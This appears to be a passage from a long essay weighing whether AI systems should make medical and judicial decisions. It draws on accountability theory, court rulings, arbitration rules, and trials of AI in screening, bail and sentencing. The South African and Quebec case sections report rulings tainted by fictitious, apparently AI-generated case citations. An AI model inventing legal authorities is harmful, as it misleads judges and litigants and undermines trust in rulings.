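Miller argues that machines can't hold institutional roles because nobody can have authority over them. A hospital has a legitimate power to direct a doctor, who has duties in return, whereas it can only control a machine by switching it off or changing its code. The duties of a role also come partly from the good that the institution exists to provide, and partly from moral limits on how to provide it. People in these roles often have to judge whether a good end justifies a harmful means. Miller thinks robots can't do this because they can't recognise moral considerations.

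Miller limits this claim to existing robots and those likely to follow soon. His examples include military drones, but language models are a harder case. If a manager told the clinic's model to stop opioids for every patient taking them, it might correctly object that this would endanger some of them. Miller could answer that the model had produced the right words without recognising the danger as a reason against the order. A hospital can test whether the model objects in the right cases, but it has no obvious way to test whether the model recognises such reasons.

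Miller believes that what organisations do consists of what their members do together, which gives him a reply to the problem that companies also seem to pose for him. A bank can be the trustee of a child's inheritance, which is a role with duties, but he can say that the bank's staff carry out those duties.

His view still lets machines perform tasks under human control, so a doctor might hold the role while software made nearly all the decisions. Utah planned something close to this for Phase Three of the Doctronic pilot.

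### What else a doctor does

Doctors have power over patients but don't usually judge them, so the case for a human doctor rests more on what she can do besides deciding correctly, such as sharing a difficult choice or apologising.

A man with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring. A British trial called ProtecT compared the three in 1,643 men. After fifteen years, about 3% had died of the disease, with no clear difference between the groups. But surgery caused more incontinence and sexual problems, while the cancer spread in more of the men assigned to monitoring. The best option for a particular man depends on which of these harms he would mind most, and a machine can't settle that by estimating the risks more accurately.

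Software could record the priorities of a patient considering surgery, and it might give him more time to explain them than a busy surgeon would. But many patients in his position ask the doctor what she would do. If she recommends surgery and he is incontinent two years later, he can go back to her. She can't undo the operation, but she can acknowledge her part in the choice.

The effect of an apology also depends on who makes it. In 2003 the law professor Jennifer Robbennolt asked people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered a settlement. Without an apology, 52% were inclined to accept. This rose to 73% when the cyclist apologised and took responsibility, but fell to 35% when he only expressed sympathy. The study was small and wasn't about medicine, but it suggests that people care more about someone accepting responsibility than about kind words. A language model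 is good at kind words but can't take on a duty to put things right, although Kiener's medical director could do so on the clinic's behalf.

A human doctor matters most when a decision depends on what the patient values, or after something has gone badly wrong. Few patients need one to renew their blood pressure pills. An unconscious patient can't share in a choice, and a correct X-ray reading is just as useful whether a person or software made it. But clinics can't always predict which cases will need a doctor. A patient asking for more blood pressure pills may mention that she no longer cares whether they work. A clinic could let software handle routine cases as long as any patient could reach a doctor quickly.

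Human involvement isn't always enough. At a California hospital in 2019, a doctor told Ernest Quintana, 78, that he was dying. The doctor spoke through a video screen on a robot at his bedside. Quintana's family could question a qualified human, but they thought someone should have come in person.

Judges also face choices that accuracy can't settle. Eric Alston and William Lehr describe three kinds in a paper whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*. In the first, the law did not anticipate the situation. In the second, the legal standard is too imprecise to decide the case even when everyone agrees on the facts. In the third, the judge must weigh things that have no common measure. Alston and Lehr argue that judges then have to draw on human values that people still dispute and keep renegotiating.

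In a custody dispute between two good parents, one may offer a more stable home and the other a closer relationship, and often no later event will show which mattered more. It makes little sense to say that software would make fewer errors in such a case. The parents may reasonably want the decision to come from a person who has to defend it. A claim for an unpaid phone bill usually raises no such difficulty.

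### A school dispute in Johannesburg

Judges have begun to say in their rulings that a human must decide. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a wealthy divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge (a lawyer serving temporarily) ruled against him and ordered the children to stay where they were while the father appealed. But the acting judge's reasons contained eleven faulty references to earlier cases. One of the cases, *Lubbe v Volkswagon*, didn't exist, and the mother's lawyer hadn't supplied it.

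Three judges upheld the order on July 31, 2026. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case. She did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself. But she wrote that "judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent". If she had been able to conclude that a machine had really made the decision, she would have held that this breached the judge's oath and violated the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court.

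Her remarks are one judge's opinion about something the court didn't decide, so they don't bind later courts, but they state the view clearly. Opperman reconsidered the order using real cases and reached the same result, so the father would have lost anyway. She still thought that a machine's decision would have wronged him.

Opperman also quoted a stricter ruling that India's Supreme Court had made four weeks earlier. It held that courts must set aside a decision if even "an iota" of fake AI-generated material entered into it, whether or not the material affected the outcome. In the Johannesburg case, that rule could have left two children unsure of their school midway through the year because of mistakes that didn't change the outcome.

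The case also shows that a human decision-maker can be hard to hold accountable. South Africa's constitutional procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. Courts can stop appointing an acting judge, but as Opperman pointed out, this imposes no penalty and leaves nothing on the public record. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers and keeps its power over them after they leave the bench.

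### An arbitrator in Quebec

In April, the Quebec Superior Court (2026) set aside an arbitrator's award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, finding that AI had in effect made the decision. The Nevada court in *Phillips v. Parlade* left that question open. In the Quebec case, an association of care residences had lost a dispute with a public health authority over a contractual deadline, and every legal authority the arbitrator relied on was fictitious. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

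Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award because people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect him to decide the case himself. Sookman (2026), who published translated extracts, connects this reasoning with an old legal principle that whoever decides a case must have heard it. The judge couldn't annul the award just because it was wrong in law, since Quebec courts may not review the merits of an arbitration. He also rejected the association's argument that the outcome was contrary to public policy, noting that a higher court had upheld a similar deadline.

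Sheehan also held decision-makers to stricter duties than lawyers when they use AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that these duties are stricter because a ruling's legitimacy depends on reasons from the person who made it. If the arbitrator's reasons are worthless, the health authority's lawyers can't repair the award by writing better ones.

Some of Sheehan's reasons do concern accuracy. He quoted an earlier court's observation that people often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to write down the reasons for it. An arbitrator who leaves the writing to a machine therefore loses a useful check on his own judgment. Sheehan also thought that the failure had probably affected the result, and he said that minor or limited use of AI might not invalidate an award. It is therefore unclear what he would have done about an award that AI had written without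 mistakes.

The question might never reach a court. Invented cases revealed this arbitrator's reliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such mistakes. As models make fewer of them, a ban on delegation will be harder to enforce unless arbitrators must disclose or record how they used AI.

Arbitrators have always had some help, too. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an award in 1999 as a trainee for the arbitrator who employed him. The losing company found out from the bill and went to court. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the assistance and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. An arbitrator who told a language model what he had decided and why, and then reworked its draft, would probably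 also have exercised his own judgment. The arbitrator in Quebec, by contrast, did not even check whether the cases existed.

### Agreeing to a machine

In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes that need no witnesses. The software summarises each side's submissions, and both sides check the summaries. It then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises. The software may have a larger part in the decision than many judges would accept, but both sides know about it in advance and agree to it.

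Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, thinks courts should not impose a machine's decision on anyone who hasn't given fully informed consent (*The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, 2026). In his view, the right to a human judge is so deeply entrenched that only legislation could change it. He is nonetheless enthusiastic about AI, and points out that eBay reportedly resolves 90% of its 60 million disputes a year without human intervention. He sees no objection in principle when competent businesses agree to let a machine decide their disputes.

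On this view, people are entitled to a human decision but can give it up, much as they give up a public trial when they agree to arbitrate. This is hard to reconcile with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, because if a judgment has to be part of democratic self-government, two litigants can't waive that requirement on everyone's behalf. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that arbitration is a private service and that their argument concerns the public courts.

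However, parties who consent may have little choice. The two sides in the Quebec case had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten names. A small roofing firm might have to accept AI arbitration to get work from a large builder whose standard contract requires it.

Cost and delay also put pressure on people. Suppose software would decide a claim for unpaid wages in ten minutes for free, while a judge would take a year. A worker who is behind on her rent will choose the software whatever she thinks of it, and human judges may end up mostly hearing people who can afford to wait. A government could make the choice more genuine by letting anyone who loses before the software have a judge decide the case from scratch. Vos raises the possibility of keeping a final appeal to a human judge in every case, but leaves the question open.

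A human's final review may also provide little scrutiny. Vos thinks economic and time pressures will inevitably lead a judge faced with 1,000 machine recommendations to approve them. An arbitrator in a small construction dispute is under the same pressures, because the service is cheap only if she spends much less time on the case than she would without the software.

### What public courts allow

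The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats software that helps judges interpret the facts or apply the law as high-risk, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such software effectively. As Vos observes, this doesn't prevent machines from advising judges on the outcome. The high-risk category also covers software that arbitrators use in a similar way, so two European companies probably couldn't agree to arbitration without human oversight. People sometimes cite the Act as a ban on robot judges, and one of its recitals does say that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, only help courts to interpret the law and don't impose duties themselves.

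Australian judges generally may not use generative AI for decision-making, according to a speech by the federal judge Emilios Kyrou, summarised in MLex's *Australian judge warns against AI use in decision-making* (2026).

Estonia has automated its courts much less than its reputation suggests. *Wired* reported in 2019 that the country's justice ministry was developing a "robot judge" to decide claims of less than €7,000, which the ministry denied. The ministry did want to automate some steps in court procedure, including parts of the process for payment orders.

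In some debt-collection procedures, a creditor applies for a repayment order, and a judge hears the case only if the debtor objects. Software could handle the undisputed claims without taking over much judging, because there is usually nothing to judge. But a debtor who never opens the notice could then lose without any human having considered the case. This risk is not new, since clerks who process undisputed claims in bulk don't consider each one very closely.

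## How accurate machines are beside doctors and judges

Some people would let a machine decide wherever it makes fewer or less harmful errors than a person, even if nobody can hold the machine accountable. This view depends on evidence about error rates, and that evidence is much better in medicine than in law. But even in medicine, the best trials have mostly tested software that helps doctors rather than replacing them.

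### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI scored each woman's scans for cancer risk from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancer, but a radiologist still read every scan.

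The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This difference is the 12% in AusDoc's headline, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show only that the AI system was not more than 20% worse. It narrowly met that goal, since the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

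According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a measure known as sensitivity. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other (338 against 262), but only about 11 fewer women had interval cancers (roughly 82 against 93, calculated from the rates). Some of the other extra cancers were probably growing slowly, and later screening would have found them. Some might never have caused trouble. It will take longer follow-up to find out how many.

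A larger German study, PRAIM, followed 463,094 women at twelve screening sites. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women for more tests. The researchers didn't randomise the women, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is less reliable than MASAI's.

### Diagnosis and treatment advice

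Language models can advise on far more illnesses than a mammography program can, but fewer studies have followed real patients. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 visits. A model checked the clinician's notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes, and the clinician decided what to do. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who didn't. It is less clear that patients benefited. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

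Dan Zeltzer and colleagues compared software's advice with what doctors eventually did in 461 virtual urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Reviewers rated the software's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the doctors' in 67%. They rated 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' as potentially harmful. However, the software made no recommendation when its confidence was low, so the comparison leaves out some of its hardest cases. K Health, which makes the software, funded the study.

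Tests of AI working alone have mostly used written cases. In one, researchers in Boston gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of fewer than eighty emergency patients as they stood at triage. The model gave the right diagnosis, or something very close, for about two thirds of the patients, while two experienced doctors with the same records did so for roughly half. Microsoft reported a much bigger gap in 2025 on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where its best system got 85.5% right and 21 doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague, and the journal publishes such cases because they are unusual.

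These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. Written cases would still be a limited test, though, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. To test models without that help, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults a medical scenario each and asked them to work out what was wrong, using either a language model or whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios, the models alone identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the group without them. The people using models often left out important details or didn't accept a correct suggestion.

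### What counts as a right answer in law

A diagnosis is right if the patient has the disease. What makes a court's decision right depends on the kind of case. A judge who sets bail is partly predicting whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and later events can prove her wrong. In many contract disputes, the right answer is the one that follows from settled law, which other lawyers can check. But people also object to legally correct rulings that they think are unjust, and there is no agreed test for whether a ruling is just.

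The law sometimes refers to ordinary opinion. For example, whether a driver was careless depends on how a reasonable person would have driven. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated three experiments on lay people with language models in their place, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced the human patterns, including some that contradict the textbooks. Their judgments of carelessness, for instance, depended more on what other people usually do than on weighing costs against benefits. The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

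Agreement with other judges is a weaker measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 study of criminal sentencing, used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, though it states that nobody knows the correct one. Every model was closer to the average than the judges were. But if ten judges give sentences spread between 12 and 36 months, with an average of 24, a program that always answers 22 will be closer to the average than most of them without any information about the case. A judge who departed from the average because of something unusual about the defendant would look inaccurate. Doctronic's 97% agreement with doctors has the same weakness.

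### The defendants nobody released

Even a prediction can be hard to check. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants before trial and jails the other 30. Anyone can count how many of the 70 miss their court dates. But if software would have released ten of the 30, nobody knows how those ten would have behaved, because they were in jail.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome (the "label") exists only for people the judge released. If the ten had been released, they might not have behaved like other released defendants with similar records, since the judge may have jailed them for something the records don't contain, such as a threat they made in court.

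Jon Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem in a 2018 study of New York City, where judges received cases more or less at random and some released many more defendants than others. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers could take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour was on record, and have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. The algorithm and the strict judge would then each have released 80 people from similar groups, and the researchers could compare how many missed court.

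The algorithm did better than the strict judges. In a broader simulation, it reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. That simulation had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. It also counted only the risk of missing court, and a judge may have had other reasons to release a defendant, such as a job or children.

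The judges in that study did not see the algorithm's predictions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang later studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. They also accounted for selective labels. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had overruled cases at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

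In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, the score New Jersey uses. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that seeing the score did not clearly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail, and that following its recommendations automatically would have made them less accurate. A language model they tested also did worse than the judge. The score is a simple points system and the model is no longer current, so the result is only weak evidence about the best software available now. Still, it means Kleinberg's finding can't be assumed to hold for every algorithm in every court.

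### A war crimes appeal

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested whether language models follow settled law by giving them cases that researchers had already given to human judges.

*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016) describes an experiment in which American federal judges heard the appeal of a commander convicted of aiding war crimes. Half of the judges got a precedent that supported the conviction, and half got one that pointed towards reversing it. The commander was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. The commander's character swayed the judges, who paid little attention to the precedent, although law professors had expected the precedent to have more influence.

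Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a commander's appeal against his conviction 100 times. The model mostly followed the precedent and ignored the commander's character. It differed most from judges who decided the same case when the commander was remorseful and the precedent supported his conviction. The model upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. Ninety-one law students had earlier decided the case much as the model did.

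Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but this didn't make it more lenient. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules. It still upheld the conviction, but added some remarks about the realities of modern warfare.

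The judges who disregarded the precedent weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it was persuasive rather than binding. There were also only 31 judges. Few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal, so Posner and Saran next used a case about a car accident.

### A car accident in Kansas

The second case came from Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. A driver has badly injured his passenger, and a court has valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

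In half the versions, the case is in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it is in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which person seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

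Sixty-one federal judges had 50 minutes each to decide a case, and 52% reached the legally correct answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case papers to GPT-5 200 times, and it was correct every time, as was Gemini 3 Pro. Older models ranged from 92% down to 50%. GPT-4.1 was one of the models at 50%, but not because it guessed. In every run it applied the law of the state where the two people in the case lived, which is always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming.

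The 52% makes the judges look more random than they were. Posner and Saran's results for the eight versions can be grouped by whether the law required the judge to apply the cap. This is the share of judges who followed the law, giving each version equal weight:

| | Law requires the cap | Law doesn't require the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 67% | 88% |
| South Dakota (standard) | 26% | 65% |

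These percentages are rough because only about eight judges saw each version, but they fit Posner and Saran's suggestion that judges disliked the cap and avoided it more often when the law was vague enough to let them. Some judges also made plain mistakes, such as being wrong about where the passenger lived.

Posner and Saran doubt that every South Dakota decision counted as an error was wrong, since the standard allows judges to weigh other connections to a state. In Wyoming, which is the fairer comparison, the judges averaged 77% and GPT-5 still scored 100%.

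However, the 200 runs are closer to asking one very consistent judge the same few questions repeatedly than to asking 200 judges. If GPT-5 had misunderstood the Wyoming rule, it might have got every Wyoming case wrong, as GPT-4.1 did.

### Is it better to follow the rule?

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Few people would, but much of what students lack is experience of things these experiments didn't test, like questioning a witness or noticing that a lawyer is bluffing. The model's agreement with students about a precedent doesn't mean it shares their other weaknesses.

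The better argument against strict rule-following is that rules can be unjust, and judges who bend them help improve the law. The damages cap that some judges in the experiment avoided is a good example. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, including Kansas's own in 2019, soon after the experiment.

But those courts struck down caps openly, with reasons that a legislature or another court could answer. Most of the opinions in the experiment didn't mention the cap's effect on the passenger's award. If a judge chose Nebraska law to avoid the cap but wrote only about where the parties lived, the driver, who would have to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself, couldn't challenge her real reason on appeal. A judge who applied the cap and wrote that she thought it unjust would have been easier to hold to account.

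Following rules also makes rulings predictable, which helps people settle disputes without going to court. It helps the passenger less, because she would get a third of what the court thought her injuries were worth.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compares how three language models, lay people, and legal professionals, including judges, handled conflicts between rules and justice across about 50,000 decisions. The models didn't balance the two as people did, but their decisions varied much less. A court that adopted such a model would have fewer arbitrary differences between similar cases, but it would also lose some of the disagreement among judges that legislatures can use to see where a rule is causing trouble.

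### Questions without a settled answer

Models have been much less consistent when the law is unclear. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how they interpret legal language and found that changing the format of a question could completely change their conclusion. Their answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with human judgments.

Carissa Chen put 100 questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports her conclusion that the same product may answer the same question differently a few months later. A person's view on a question such as whether a tomato is a vegetable probably won't change in that time.

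Newer models may be more consistent, but they could still disagree with one another. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model is now an exercise of legal judgment, because models take different sides in an old dispute over whether a contract is a promise or a choice between performing and paying damages. An experiment could not count either position as an error. But whoever buys the software for a court would settle the question for everyone who appears there, probably without knowing it.

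### When a human reviewer helps

When a decision is yes or no and the reviewer disagrees with the machine, one of them must be right. So a reviewer improves accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor overrules it in eight. If she is right in three of them and wrong in five, the total falls to 88. (Where one kind of error is much worse than the other, as with a missed cancer and a false alarm, overruling the machine may be worthwhile even if she is usually wrong.)

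Correcting a machine gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 when they pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI did better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's own.

A reviewer is most useful when she knows something the machine doesn't, which seems to be what distinguished the best 10% of bail judges. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found something similar with radiologists reading chest X-rays. Their software was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the software didn't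 have, did help. The researchers concluded that a hospital would usually do better to send each X-ray to either the software or a radiologist than to have radiologists use the software.

The order in which software and radiologists assess a scan also matters, because the second can catch the first's mistakes. In the German screening study, the software showed a "safety net" alert only after a radiologist had read a highly suspicious scan as normal. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had labelled normal.

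Alerts only work if people act on them. Clinicians at the Nairobi clinics at first left many of the most serious alerts unresolved. The share left unresolved fell substantially only after managers coached the clinicians and tracked how they responded.

Reviewers may also get worse at the job. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the months before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes could check for a loss of skill by having them occasionally work without it.

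## Should the more accurate decision-maker decide?

According to the accuracy-first view, whoever makes fewer or less harmful errors should decide. People who hold this view value accountability mainly because it prevents errors and helps those who suffer from them, so they see no reason to insist on a human if using a machine results in less harm.

Woods (2022) argues in *Robophobia* that people are biased against machines that make decisions, and that this bias harms people whether or not it is unfair to machines. If doctors miss 20 cancers in a group of patients and software would miss 12, a hospital that relies on the doctors instead must account for eight more missed cancers.

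### Judging a machine by its record

The philosopher James Moor set out an early version of the view in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), arguing that the only way to find out how well a computer makes a particular kind of decision is to test it.

The right way to test a decision-maker depends on the decision. If a bettor regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain his choices. But no later event will show that an essay deserved a B, so checking a professor's grading means looking at his reasons. Moor says that betting has clear standards and grading has fuzzy ones. Reading a mammogram is closer to betting, and deciding custody is closer to grading.

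Moor thought computers could meet fuzzy standards too. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Moor could also imagine a program defending its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Weizenbaum had objected that computers would always be outsiders to human affairs. Moor replied that outsiders may lack information, but a well-informed outsider can still be competent, as a visiting doctor often is.

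He also rejected the rule that people must always be able to override a computer. He thought that if computers drove more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people took over, there would be a strong moral case for not letting people take over. The same reasoning would count against human sign-off wherever reviewers make the results worse.

Moor made one exception, which was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which matter most. He thought this would hardly limit computers, because people rarely change their basic goals. Johnson (2025) replies in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that values and computer decisions are too intertwined to separate.

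Johnson's objection seems stronger for law than for medicine. A hospital can decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed cancer, then set its software accordingly. A language model that awards custody has to weigh a stable home against a close relationship in each case, and probably nobody has told it how much each should count. Moor's exception might therefore exclude computers from much of the work judges do.

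He didn't think a competent machine ended human responsibility either. Since "one cannot sue a computer", people have to keep asking how competent it is, how anyone knows, and why using it is better than using a person. He worried that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

### Aspirin without an explanation

In a 2019 article, the philosopher Alex John London defended medical AI whose workings nobody can explain. Some critics wanted hospitals to use simpler programs that doctors could follow, even less accurate ones. London called a blanket preference for such programs "simply a lethal prejudice", because less accurate tests miss disease or lead to needless treatment.

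He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on convincing explanations, on the other hand, have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

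This is a good argument against demanding explanations of how a tool works, but a weaker one for letting the tool decide. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin relieves pain can still tell a patient why she chose it for him, and the patient can tell her about his stomach ulcer. Similarly, Blackman's 2025 review of the debate finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against unexplained medical AI in general.

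London would also have regulators approve each software system only for the specific tasks that tests had shown it could do reliably, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Before hospitals used a system, researchers would compare it with ordinary care in trials that measured what happened to patients.

Some doctors and researchers now want AI to handle certain cases by itself. In a 2025 *New York Times* article, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol suggested that it could handle routine work such as normal chest X-rays, leaving doctors more time for difficult cases. This division of work depends on knowing in advance which cases are routine, which is hard.

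### A contest for judges

London's approach requires outcomes that researchers can count, which courts often lack. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes testing AI judges by whether they persuade experts. He names the test after John Henry, the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill.

The program and, say, ten average judges would write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read them without knowing which ones the program wrote. If the program's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's did, Volokh would accept it as a judge. He wouldn't require it to beat the best judges, because most people don't get the best judges.

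Volokh compares giving AI judicial power to promoting a junior lawyer. A law firm checks her drafts one at a time until it trusts her judgment, then makes her a partner and stops checking. AI would begin by drafting opinions for judges, and businesses could try it as an arbitrator before any court gave it power over people who hadn't agreed to it. He thinks American courts would need constitutional changes before giving it that power.

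For disputes about facts, Volokh would instead have the contestants watch recorded testimony in cases where the organisers knew the truth, perhaps from evidence that emerged later. The panel would count how often each contestant was right.

Some critics say that a program can't really follow rules or keep an oath. Volokh answers that oaths are a means of getting fair and sound decisions, so a program that produces such decisions doesn't need one. Likewise, he argues that if the panel finds the program's rulings more compassionate than the judges', litigants get what they wanted, even if the program feels nothing.

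But a persuasive opinion can be wrong. A persuasive program might convince the panel that the father should have custody, when it could have argued just as convincingly for the mother. Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to lawyers, but those judges heard from a lawyer on each side. The contest would be safer if the panel also read the best available opinion for the opposite result.

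Volokh also accepts that the program's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, as is often true of people. So his AI judge could win the contest and still be unable to tell CK, the woman the phone company refused, which principles were "actually applied" to her.

Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, summarises Zoe McCallum's article of the same name, which argues that AI knows the law thoroughly, isn't affected by the time of day, and is far less biased than people. Downes replies that people sense countless details about one another that they can't put into words. That may be true, but a judge who relies on such details can't explain them to the losing parent. If these details improve her predictions, the improvement should be measurable in tests like those on bail judges, most of whom did worse when they overruled an algorithm.

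### What a remedy is worth

How much harm an error does can depend on who made it, which complicates the accuracy-first view. A victim who gets a mistake corrected or receives compensation is better off than one who doesn't. The following invented figures illustrate how much this can matter.

In 10,000 decisions, humans make 200 errors and a machine makes 120. Remedies reach 90% of the humans' victims but only 30% of the machine's, because it is harder to find out what went wrong and whom to complain to when a machine decides. A remedy restores a share v of what the victim lost, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

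If each unrepaired error counts as one unit of harm, the humans leave 200(1 − 0.9v) units and the machine leaves 120(1 − 0.3v). These are equal when 144v = 80, or v is about 0.56. The last column of the table shows what happens if the machine's victims get remedies as often as the humans' victims do.

| Share of the loss a remedy restores (v) | Harm left by humans | Harm left by machine, 30% get a remedy | Harm left by machine, 90% get a remedy |
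|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 155 | 111 | 93 |
| 0.56 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 65 | 93 | 39 |
| 1 | 20 | 84 | 12 |

With the 30% remedy rate, the machine does less harm than the humans when v is below 0.56 and more when v is above it. A missed cancer that has spread has a low v, because money can pay for the patient's care but can't restore her health. A wrongly refused refund has a v close to 1, because a court can order the company to pay it with interest. A custody error probably falls in between, because a court can change the order but can't give the mother back the year she missed.

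The example raises a problem for the common suggestion that courts should start by using AI for small money disputes, because those are the disputes in which the less accurate humans do better. Posner and Saran, for instance, imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes that need only the mechanical application of rules. But they would let human judges review the results, which could raise the remedy rate.

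If 90% of the machine's victims get a remedy, the remaining harm is 120(1 − 0.9v), which is three fifths of the harm the humans leave for any v below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A remedy that exactly repairs the loss has a v of 1, so the machine does less harm unless remedies leave victims substantially better off than before the error. When v is 1, the machine does less harm even with a lower remedy rate than the humans', as long as more than about 83% of its victims get a remedy.

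The 90% is also a high estimate for humans. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. If only 2% of the humans' victims in the example got a remedy, the machine would do less harm even if none of its victims got one.

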